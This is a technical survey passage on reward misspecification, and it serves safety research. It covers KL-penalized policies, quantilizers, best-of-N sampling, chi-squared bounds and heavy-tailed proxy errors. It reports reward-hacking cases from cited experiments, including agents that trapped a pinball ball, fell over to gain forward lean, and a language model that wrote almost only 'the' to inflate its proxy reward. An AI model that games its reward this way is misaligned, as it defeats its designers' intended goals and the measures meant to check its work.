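Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result for sequences of decisions and any convex penalty on the policy. Their adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the original. Under an entropy bonus, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as it lowers the reward. They also prove that the best regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This second result adds little for a single decision with a KL penalty, because the worst-case reward is then constant and every policy is optimal for it.

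In sequential problems, the adversary can alter rewards differently in each state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained policies in a small grid where picking up a reward pill earned 5 points and stepping in water lost 1. In the state next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With a weaker penalty, the policy was almost deterministic and was robust only to smaller reductions in reward. These experiments illustrate the adversary's strategy, but they do not test whether real reward errors resemble it.

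### Which errors the adversary may use

The guarantee is relevant only if the true reward V belongs to the adversary's set, which requires E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

For V to be in the set, Jensen's inequality requires that the proxy not overrate actions on average under the reference, so if it overrates some, it must underrate others. In the running example it only overrates, so V is outside the set for every β. Adding a constant to V can fix this without changing which policy is best. At β = 4, raising every true reward by 0.076 would put V in the set, and the guarantee subtracts this same amount.

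Large overestimates must also be exponentially rare. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the reference produces an action the proxy overrates by *u* or more can be at most exp(−u/β). For β = 1 and an error of 12, the limit is about one answer in 163,000, which the exploit exceeds at one in 1,000.

The set allows larger errors on rarer actions, which fits the expectation that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers. However, the limit grows slowly. The proxy may overrate a single action by at most β log(1/π0(a)), which is 6.9β for an action with probability one in 1,000 and 13.8β for one in a million. This logarithmic relationship comes from the choice of KL divergence, not from how people judge answers.

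Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, suggest that this kind of robustness could help with learned or misspecified rewards. They study an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without specifying a reference. Their robust set depends on the policy, so the adversary can observe what the policy does and concentrate its changes there. They found that the robustness appeared only when the weight on entropy was fairly large. One of their demonstrations tested robustness to a change in the environment, not to an error in the reward. A robot trained with the bonus learned several routes for pushing a puck and often got around a new obstacle, while a deterministic policy almost always hit it.

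Brekelmans and colleagues object to how this analysis describes the set. Without reference probabilities, the constraint for a single decision is Σ exp((U − r)/β) ≤ 1. Every term in the sum is positive, so with two or more actions each r(a) must be higher than U(a), and the policy is robust only to increases in reward. Using KL divergence from a uniform reference allows the adversary to lower some rewards, yet gives the same policy because the two objectives differ only by a constant, which is 6.9β for a thousand actions.

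The same policy can thus have different robust sets. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) instead starts from a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, its set for the KL penalty is smaller than theirs and has a different shape, but the worst case over either set gives the same objective.

It is also easy to find some adversary for any policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards, there is a reward for which entropy-regularized learning produces the robust policy. The proof sets this reward to log π*(a), where π* is the robust policy, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first. Other convex penalties have their own adversaries. A proof that KL-penalized choice is robust to some set of rewards is therefore weak evidence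 for using it. A designer also needs a reason to think the true reward is in or near that set.

### Who could know the cost of the proxy error

To calculate the guarantee, the designer needs E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]. This average is over the reference, so the designer can estimate it before training by sampling answers from the reference and comparing their proxy rewards with careful judgements of their true rewards.

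Rare errors make this estimate unreliable, as they did the estimate of root-mean-square error in the RLHF bounds. In the running example at β = 1, the exploit accounts for more than 99% of the exponential moment, so a designer whose sample contains no exploit will estimate a correction of zero and a guaranteed true reward of 0.16, when the correct guarantee is −4.93.

A confidence limit on the probability of unseen errors would avoid this mistake, but it requires many judgements. Suppose the reference gives ordinary answers 90% of the time and good answers 10% of the time, as far as anyone has seen. The designer checks n answers, finds none that the proxy overrates, and somehow knows that no error can exceed 12. With 95% confidence, the probability of an overrated answer is at most about 3/n, so the cost is at most

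β log( 1 + (3/n)(exp(12/β) − 1) ).

The designer would have to check about 19,000 answers at β = 4, and about 8 million at β = 1, to guarantee a true reward above 0.1, the reference's expected proxy reward. A weaker penalty requires more checking because it lets the policy put more probability on errors too rare to appear in the sample.

These calculations are again subject to sampling error, but the sample now consists of true rewards. The checks must be better than the judgements that trained the reward model, because a judge fooled by the exploit would record no error. Even with reliable judges, the designer needs an upper limit on how much the proxy can overrate an answer, and a sample without errors cannot provide one.

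## Quantilizers and limits on the density ratio

The KL guarantee for a fixed proxy error depends on an exponential moment of that error, which a single rare exploit can dominate. A designer who knows only the average error under the reference can still get a guarantee by limiting the density ratio, so that no action's probability exceeds a set multiple of its reference probability.

### Taylor's rule and its guarantee

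In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with such a limit, the quantilizer. It ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. Actions above the cutoff keep their relative reference probabilities:

Q(a) = π0(a)/q above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 below it.

If one action straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the reference, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests human behaviour as the reference, which would make the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

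The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c be any cost that is never negative. Since Q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ π0(a)c(a)/q = E_π0[c]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the reference's expected cost, even if nobody knows which actions are costly. To turn this into a guarantee about true reward, take the cost to be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, max(Δ, 0), and let k be its average under the reference. Then

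E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

Like the KL guarantee, this holds for a fixed, systematic error and has no failure probability.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough. A standard objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer and let it decide, since doing so is often good enough. A quantilizer mostly avoids this if the action is rare under the reference. If the reference gives building a maximizer a probability of one in a million per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it with probability at most one in 100,000.

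### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and averages at most k under the reference. For any policy π, the worst possible expected cost is then

k × (the largest density ratio π(a)/π0(a)).

The new policy's expected cost can't exceed this bound, by the argument above. It equals the bound when only the action *a* with the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a) has a cost. If that cost is k/π0(a), the expected cost is k under the reference policy and k × π(a)/π0(a) under the new policy.

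To keep the worst case to at most k/q, the designer must therefore keep every density ratio to at most 1/q. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under that limit by giving the highest-scoring action all the probability the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. With any other policy within the limit, the designer could move some probability to a higher-scoring action.

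Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that choosing one action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations can have an almost unlimited worst-case cost. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny reference probability, so putting all the probability on one of them gives an enormous density ratio. KL-penalized choice is less prone to this problem because it randomizes. In the running example, tilting with β = 1 makes no action more than 6.3 times as likely as under the reference distribution. But a quantilizer with the same limit of 6.3 gets an expected proxy reward of 0.64, compared with 0.24 for tilting, and a true reward of 0.56, compared with 0.17.

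The guarantee also determines the best q. Lowering the cutoff slightly adds a few more actions, and this raises the guaranteed reward only if their proxy reward is higher than the current guarantee. At the best cutoff, therefore, the proxy reward equals the guaranteed true reward. If k is zero, this rule leads to maximizing proxy reward over the actions the reference takes. If k is large compared with the differences in proxy reward, it leads to copying the reference.

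### The running example

The reference gives the exploit a probability of 0.001 and the good answer 0.1. With q = 0.1, the exploit takes up the first 0.001 of probability in the top tenth, and the good answer takes up the other 0.099. Dividing by q gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and the good answer 0.99.

| Policy | P(good) | P(exploit) | KL from reference | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
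|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.09 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.204 | 0.18 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2.29 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.44 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Tilting, β = 0.267 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 2.29 | 1.13 | −1.97 |

The last row shows exponential tilting with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer with q = 0.1. Tilting gets more proxy reward than the quantilizer because it maximizes proxy reward for a given KL divergence. But much of that reward comes from the exploit, which tilting makes 259 times as likely. Even with the best β, tilting reaches a true reward of only 0.18.

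Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the exploit ten times as likely and reduces the true reward by one point. The KL divergence barely changes because most of the probability stays on good answers.

In this example the guarantee is exact, because the exploit is the only overrated action and has the largest density ratio. The average overestimate k is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, so for q = 0.1 the guaranteed true reward is 1.01 − 0.012/0.1 = 0.89, which equals the actual value. The best q is 0.101, just enough to include every good answer. The KL guarantee, by contrast, was below the reference's own true reward at every finite β.

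The designer still has to know k, and a small sample may contain no exploits. However, the guarantee is much less sensitive to rare errors than the KL guarantee. In the earlier example, the designer checks n answers, finds none overrated, and knows that no error exceeds 12. With 95% confidence, k is then at most about 36/n. For q = 0.1, about 400 checks guarantee a true reward above 0.1. The KL guarantee required about 19,000 checks at β = 4 and 8 million at β = 1, because it depends on exp(12/β) instead of 12.

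Exponential tilting does better than a quantilizer for some kinds of error. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. In standard deviations of U, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected proxy reward of 1.76, while tilting with the same KL divergence gets 2.15. Half of the expected proxy reward is true reward in both cases. The quantilizer does worse because it treats all actions in the top tenth alike, even though the higher-scoring ones are better on average.

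### What each inequality requires

The quantilizer's guarantee, the chi-squared bound and the KL bound are all change-of-measure inequalities, and Hölder's inequality connects them. Write w = π/π0 for the density ratio. For a non-negative cost c and any α > 1,

E_π[c] = E_π0[wc] ≤ ( E_π0[w^α] )^(1/α) × ( E_π0[c^s] )^(1/s), where s = α/(α − 1).

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the second the cost under the reference. As α goes to infinity, the first factor approaches the largest density ratio and the second approaches the mean cost, which gives the quantilizer's bound. For α = 2 the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with √(1 + χ²) as the first factor and the root-mean-square cost as the second.

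The Rényi divergence of order α, which Bégin and colleagues used for PAC-Bayes bounds, is

D_α(π‖π0) = log( E_π0[w^α] )/(α − 1).

It never decreases as α rises. D_2 equals log(1 + χ²), D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and D_α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. The KL bound needs one more step, because the first factor in Hölder's inequality approaches 1 in that limit and the second approaches the highest possible cost. Apply Hölder's inequality to exp(h/s) instead of c, take logarithms and multiply by s:

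s log E_π[exp(h/s)] ≤ D_α(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp h].

As α approaches 1, s grows without limit and the left side approaches E_π[h]. What remains is the change-of-measure inequality behind PAC-Bayes theory.

A designer can therefore choose among three limits on the policy. A limit on the density ratio is the strictest, but it requires only the mean of the cost. A chi-squared limit requires the second moment of the cost, and a KL limit requires its exponential moment. The table applies the three bounds to the proxy error in the running example, using the best multiplier t for the KL bound.

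| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Tilting with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 259 |
| Limit from density ratio and mean error | 0.12 | 3.10 |
| Limit from chi-squared and second moment | 1.19 | 3.19 |
| Limit from KL and exponential moment | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Actual average proxy error | 0.12 | 3.10 |

The KL bound is the same for both policies, although one has 26 times the error of the other. But which bound is tightest depends on the error. If the proxy overrated every action by 1, the average error would be 1 under any policy, and the bounds for the quantilizer would be 10 from the density ratio, 3.1 from chi-squared and 1 from KL.

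A limit on the density ratio implies a limit on KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds 1/q, the average logarithm of the ratio is at most log(1/q), which is 2.30 for q = 0.1. The converse is false, as the earlier examples with rare actions showed. Making an action with reference probability p about r times as likely adds only about p × (r log r − r + 1) to the KL divergence, and for any r this amount is negligible if p is small enough.

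The quantilizer is also the limit, as α → ∞, of the rules derived earlier for penalties on E_π0[w^α]. Those rules give each action above a cutoff a weight proportional to its distance from the cutoff raised to the power 1/(α − 1). This power approaches zero as α grows, so in the limit every action above the cutoff has the same density ratio.

### Conditional value at risk

If the designer knows the distribution of costs under the reference, and not just the mean, the bound can be tighter. The conditional value at risk at level q is the average cost in the worst fraction q of cases. Among all policies with density ratios of at most 1/q, the one with the highest expected cost would sample from the costliest fraction q of the reference, by the same argument that made the quantilizer best for proxy reward. So for every policy π within the limit,

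E_π[c] ≤ (conditional value at risk of c at level q) ≤ E_π0[c]/q.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on true reward that holds for any proxy. In the running example, the worst tenth of the reference's answers consists of the exploits and ordinary answers, and its average true reward is −0.1. No policy with density ratios of at most 10 can have a lower average, even if it follows a proxy designed to cause harm. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 2.29 could have an average true reward below −4.

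### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N actions from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Developers can use it with a language model without further training. It also limits the density ratio, because it can return an action only if that action is among the N draws, and the probability of this is at most N times the action's reference probability. The expected cost is therefore at most N times the reference's.

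In best-of-N sampling with no tied rewards, an action that beats a fraction z of the reference has a density ratio of N z^(N − 1). The ratio approaches N only for the highest-scoring actions and falls smoothly as z decreases. The KL divergence is the average log ratio under best-of-N sampling, which equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 for N = 10. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has a KL divergence of log N, or 2.30.

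In the running example, best-of-10 chooses the exploit 1.0% of the time, the good answer 64.5% of the time and an ordinary answer 34.5% of the time. It often chooses an ordinary answer because none of the ten draws is good. Its true reward is 0.55, compared with 0.89 for the quantilizer. With more draws, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.66 at N around 22, then falls to −0.05 at N = 100 as the draws become more likely to include an exploit.

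One can approximate a quantilizer in a similar way by drawing N actions and choosing one at random from the m with the highest scores. The guarantee still holds exactly, because the expected number of copies of an action among the draws is Nπ0(a) and the procedure returns each copy with probability at most 1/m, so no density ratio exceeds N/m. With 10 chosen from 100, the maximum ratio is 10 and the true reward in the example is 0.78. A small q requires many draws, which may take a long time if scoring an action is slow.

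### When the reference is unsafe

Like KL-penalized choice, a quantilizer needs a safe reference distribution, and MIRI acknowledges that the quantilizer's behaviour depends strongly on it. The exploit in the running example could become more common in the reference, at the expense of ordinary answers.

| Reference probability of exploit | Reference's true reward | Quantilizer's true reward, q = 0.1 |
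|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −10.00 |

Above 0.009, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does worse than the reference. Between 0.009 and 0.01, a larger q can still do slightly better than the reference. Above 0.01, good answers and exploits together have a negative average true reward, and no q below 1 improves on the reference.

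The same problem can arise when the designer's model of safe behaviour is inaccurate. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a billion decisions, but a model trained to imitate them takes it once in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this model could take the action 1% of the time. The KL divergence between the human and model action distributions might still be tiny, so a good average fit to human behaviour doesn't rule this out.

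### When the proxy underrates actions

The guarantee uses the proxy's average overestimate under the reference, counting underestimates as zero. This matters because a proxy whose average error is small under the reference can still have large errors in both directions. Suppose the proxy underrates ordinary answers by 1 point, overrates good answers by 9 and rates exploits correctly, and that its average error under the reference is therefore 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 drops the underrated ordinary answers, so its average error is 8.9.

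Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to proxies that may underrate an action by up to b points. If the average error under the reference is at most k, with errors in opposite directions cancelling, then

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1, each point of possible underrating lowers the guarantee by nine points. If b has no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only the reference does. Any other policy takes some action less often than the reference, and that action's hidden benefits could be what made the reference safe.

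MIRI mentions a related difficulty, that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Everyday decisions may well have large distant effects that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones that balanced them.

Carey also considers a limit in the other direction, where the proxy may underrate an action by any amount but overrates none by more than B. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing the proxy, which ensures at least the maximum of U minus B, or copying the reference. Carey states that no strategy can beat either guarantee. The proof shows only that no strategy can beat the better of the two, but this still means that a quantilizer between them can't give a better guarantee. In the running example, B is 12, so maximizing guarantees only −10 and copying the reference is better.

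So the case for quantilizing depends on the belief that the proxy may hugely overrate some actions but doesn't underrate any by much. This is plausible for a narrow task with a clear measure of success, where the proxy leaves out possible harms, but harder to defend when the proxy also leaves out benefits.

### Discarding the highest scores

It seems odd for quantilizers to keep the most extreme scores if those are the most suspicious. In a 2023 forum question listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, Alex Altair asks why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In the running example, sampling from the top 10% but skipping the top 1% would always give a good answer and a true reward of 1.

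Taylor makes no assumption about where the errors are. If the designer knows only the average cost, an adversary can place all of it on any action. Discarding the top 1% then makes things worse, because it removes the highest-scoring actions and raises the density ratio of the rest from 10 to 11.1.

A designer who has reason to expect larger errors among the highest-scoring actions can build this into the assumption. Let s(a) be the relative scale of the errors that seem plausible for action *a*, and suppose the designer has a limit on the reference average of c(a)/s(a). The worst-case cost is then proportional to the largest value of s(a) × π(a)/π0(a). The best policy again starts with the highest-scoring action and gives each action its maximum density ratio until the probability runs out, but that maximum is a tenth as large for an action with ten times the plausible error. If the designer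 makes s(a) ten times larger at the exploit's score of 2, the exploit becomes almost exactly ten times less likely than under a uniform limit, and the true reward rises from 0.89 to 0.99. Excluding the highest-scoring actions completely corresponds to making s(a) infinite for them.

A designer who fully knows how true reward and error vary together does not need to randomize. They can calculate the expected true reward at each level of proxy reward and always choose an action at the best level. But this calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about the tails of the two distributions, which are the hardest part to know.

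### Sequences of decisions

The limit on the density ratio weakens quickly as a quantilizer makes more choices. If it makes T independent choices, each with a maximum ratio of 1/q, a particular sequence of choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, six choices allow a factor of a million. If a language model quantilized each token separately with q = 0.5, the limit for a 100-token response would be about 10³⁰.

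This matters when harm comes from a combination of choices, but not when the costs of separate choices simply add up, because the total expected cost is then still at most 1/q times the reference's. Taylor gives an extreme example of a harmful combination. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference does each with probability one half. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the reference, but the policy could be writing dangerous software.

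Quantilizing the whole sequence at once restores the original guarantee but lowers performance. Suppose that in each of two rounds the system picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the reference distribution is uniform. Quantilizing each round with q = 1/8 earns 1.88 in total on average, with a maximum density ratio of 64 for the pair. Quantilizing the pair with q = 1/8 earns 1.67 on average and keeps the ratio at 8. Sampling from the reference earns 1 on average. With many more rounds, a fixed limit on the ratio for the whole sequence allows very little improvement per round.

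Vanessa Kosoy proposed an intermediate version in 2018 for Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state of the system. Instead of a cost on whole sequences, Kosoy assumes an unknown penalty attached to each state. The penalty is never negative, and its average over the states that the reference policy visits is at most 1, with later visits counting for less. Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state *s*. Maximizing the worst-case reward then means maximizing

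E_Zπ[R] − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_π0(s),

where R(s) is the proxy reward in state *s* and η sets the size of the penalty. The density ratio now compares how often the two policies visit each state, so it doesn't multiply with every step.

Sampling from the top fraction of states no longer solves the problem, because the system can't move freely between states. Kosoy shows that, with a constant discount rate, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomize. Linear programming finds the value of the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilization isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

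The drawback is the assumption that each cost depends on a single state. In the trading example, the state would have to include the record of past trades for the penalty to apply to the finished program. Each possible record would then need its own state, which would make far too many states for the algorithm to handle.

### Experiments on specification gaming

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour, known as specification gaming. The reference was a set of human demonstrations. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked these by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q.

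| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

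In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the proxy reached a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

These results don't match the theory well. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, since its true reward never exceeds the proxy, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that the theory assumes exact access to the reference distribution, while the networks learned from a finite set of demonstrations and only approximated the quantilizer. A network that imitates the top demonstrations imperfectly may take actions that no demonstrator took, which leaves its density ratio unbounded.

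The number of demonstrations may also explain part of the difference. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from only four demonstrations. A language model that has already learned a good reference distribution avoids this shortage, because it can generate as many new samples as the designer is willing to score.

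## Heavy-tailed proxy errors and the chi-squared penalty

Unlike the quantilizer's guarantee, the KL guarantee for a fixed proxy error requires the exponential moment E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] to be finite. The error has a heavy upper tail if E_π0[exp(sΔ)] is infinite for every s > 0. This happens, for example, when the probability of a large error falls only as a power of its size. The KL guarantee then subtracts an infinite amount at every β, so it gives no finite lower bound on the true reward.

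Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies close to the reference have large errors, so it matters that the guarantee is empty.

### Large rewards for almost no KL divergence

Their construction starts from a proxy reward U with a finite mean and a heavy upper tail under the reference. (Their definition of a heavy tail is slightly stricter, since the tail must stay above every exponential from some point on.) Choose a number c and a threshold t > c. The new policy raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t and scales the other probabilities down evenly. Rewards above t then contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average, however high the threshold is. For large t, the KL divergence is at most

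(c/t) × log( 1/P_π0(U > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose all actions have the same true reward, and under the reference the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The table compares this power-law tail with an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−x), for c = 10. The new policy raises the expected proxy reward by about 15 points with the power-law tail and 10 with the exponential tail.

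| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

If c also grows slowly with t, the expected proxy reward rises without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response, so one can reweight whole responses by their reward and then compute the next-token probabilities from the reweighted distribution.

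The true reward gains nothing from this if its own tails are light. By the change-of-measure inequality, for any small s > 0,

E_π[V] − E_π0[V] ≤ KL(π‖π0)/s + (1/s) log E_π0[ exp( s(V − E_π0[V]) ) ].

The last term goes to zero with s, so as the KL divergence vanishes, the expected true reward can be no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call unlimited proxy reward with no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the policy ends up about as good as the reference. But if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, because rare actions do enormous harm, the same construction applied to −V gives policies with almost no KL divergence and an arbitrarily low true reward.

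These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that maximizing E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) would more likely send both the reward and the KL divergence to infinity. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. A model under such a cap can make its exploits more extreme while barely increasing the KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is already large, it gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting the proxy less often.

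### Independent errors with light tails

Kwa and colleagues also show that the expected true reward of the best KL-penalized policy can grow without limit as β goes to zero. This happens when, under the reference, the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The last step of the printed proof assumes the conclusion, but a shorter proof works if all the exponential moments are finite. Tilting multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(V/β) × exp(Δ/β), where V is the true reward and Δ is the proxy's error. If V and Δ are independent, the second factor has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the designer had tilted by V alone. The error increases the KL divergence without reducing the true reward. The argument fails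 when the error is heavy-tailed, because the average of the second factor is then infinite.

Independence is a strong assumption. In the running example, the exploit has both the largest error and the lowest true reward. It is also hard to weaken the assumption, as Kwa and colleagues show with an error that has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from actions in that middle range, so harder selection cannot push the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because actions at the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a high score.)

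Heavy tails also affect quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues consider sampling from the reference and keeping only actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the expected true reward returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Keeping only scores above 3 retains a fraction q ≈ 0.07 of samples and gives an expected true reward of 0.78. This falls to 0.29 for scores above 10 (q ≈ 0.001) and 0.03 for scores above 100 (q ≈ 0.000001). If the errors were normally distributed, the expected true reward would approach 1. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds with heavy tails because it requires only a finite average error, but it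 weakens as q falls.

Simulations of best-of-N sampling gave the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues drew true rewards with twice the standard deviation of the errors and increased N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall in five of six cases, usually after N reached 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection barely raised the true reward at any N.

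### Tests on reward models

Whether this applies to RLHF depends on the errors of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues could not observe those errors, so they examined the distribution of the rewards instead. They used two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

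Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but statistical tests did not settle whether it was heavy in the strict sense. Llama is a much more realistic reference than random tokens, so the evidence mostly favours light tails.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. Kwa and colleagues give the policy's gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but the product is 0.019. Adding the two numbers gives 0.0257, so the sign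 of Llama's average reward may be the mistake. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence that would be enough to sample from roughly the top two millionths of Llama's responses. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, so it can't exclude a heavier tail elsewhere.

Light-tailed rewards are also weaker evidence about errors than they seem. Kwa and colleagues accept that U could have light tails while V and Δ both have heavy ones, but consider this unusual. It would happen whenever a reward model gives ordinary scores to rare answers that do enormous harm. In the running example, the exploit's true reward of −10 cannot be inferred from its proxy reward of 2.

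Kwa and colleagues then built a heavy-tailed proxy by treating a learned reward model as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B on this proxy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. This confirms that a KL target doesn't prevent the failure, though Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the rewards would have.

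### Bounded rewards

A model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and every exponential moment is finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but they count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range.

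Capping the error helps very little if the cap is high. Suppose we cap the power-law error from the table at 1,000. The policy in the second row still has an average error above 10 and a KL divergence of 0.15. The exponential moment is now finite, but errors at the cap contribute 10⁻⁹ × exp(1,000/β) to it. At β = 1, the KL guarantee therefore subtracts at least 979 points. The contribution falls below 1 only when β exceeds about 48, and with a penalty that strong, a one-point advantage in reward raises an action's odds by just 2%.

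A designer can choose a tighter limit and clip the rewards to it, which is reasonable if extreme scores are usually mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few huge gains and losses can matter more than everything else. If a designer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to account for how far gains or losses exceed the limit. The limit also has to apply to each reward separately. If the designer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward, the policy can get close to the maximum through rare, extreme exploits while keeping its KL divergence near zero.

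### A bound that requires only the variance

The chi-squared divergence gives a bound on the proxy error without any exponential moment. Let w = π/π0 again be the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[Δ] − E_π0[Δ] = E_π0[ (w − 1)(Δ − E_π0[Δ]) ] ≤ √χ²(π‖π0) × σ_Δ,

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. This is a slightly tighter form of the inequality behind the coverage coefficient in the RLHF bounds.

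For the power-law error, σ_Δ is 0.87, so any policy that raises the average error by 10 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. The three policies in the table have chi-squared divergences of about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, which rise as the KL divergence falls. A chi-squared penalty would stop the designer from choosing these policies. The bound isn't tight, since it allows the second policy an added error of 274 and the actual added error is 15.

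The bound also tolerates much larger errors on rare actions. If an action has reference probability p, its error can be about σ_Δ/√p, which is 1,000 standard deviations for an action with a probability of one in a million. A KL penalty protects against an error of at most 13.8β on the same action. If the variance is also infinite, the chi-squared bound is vacuous, like the KL bound, and only a limit on the density ratio still gives a guarantee.

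### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to determine when optimizing a proxy is safe. They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V under the reference is r > 0. Requiring r > 0 excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, such as −V. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true reward than the reference. In the running example, r is about 0.53, and maximizing the proxy leads to reward hacking because the resulting policy always selects the exploit.

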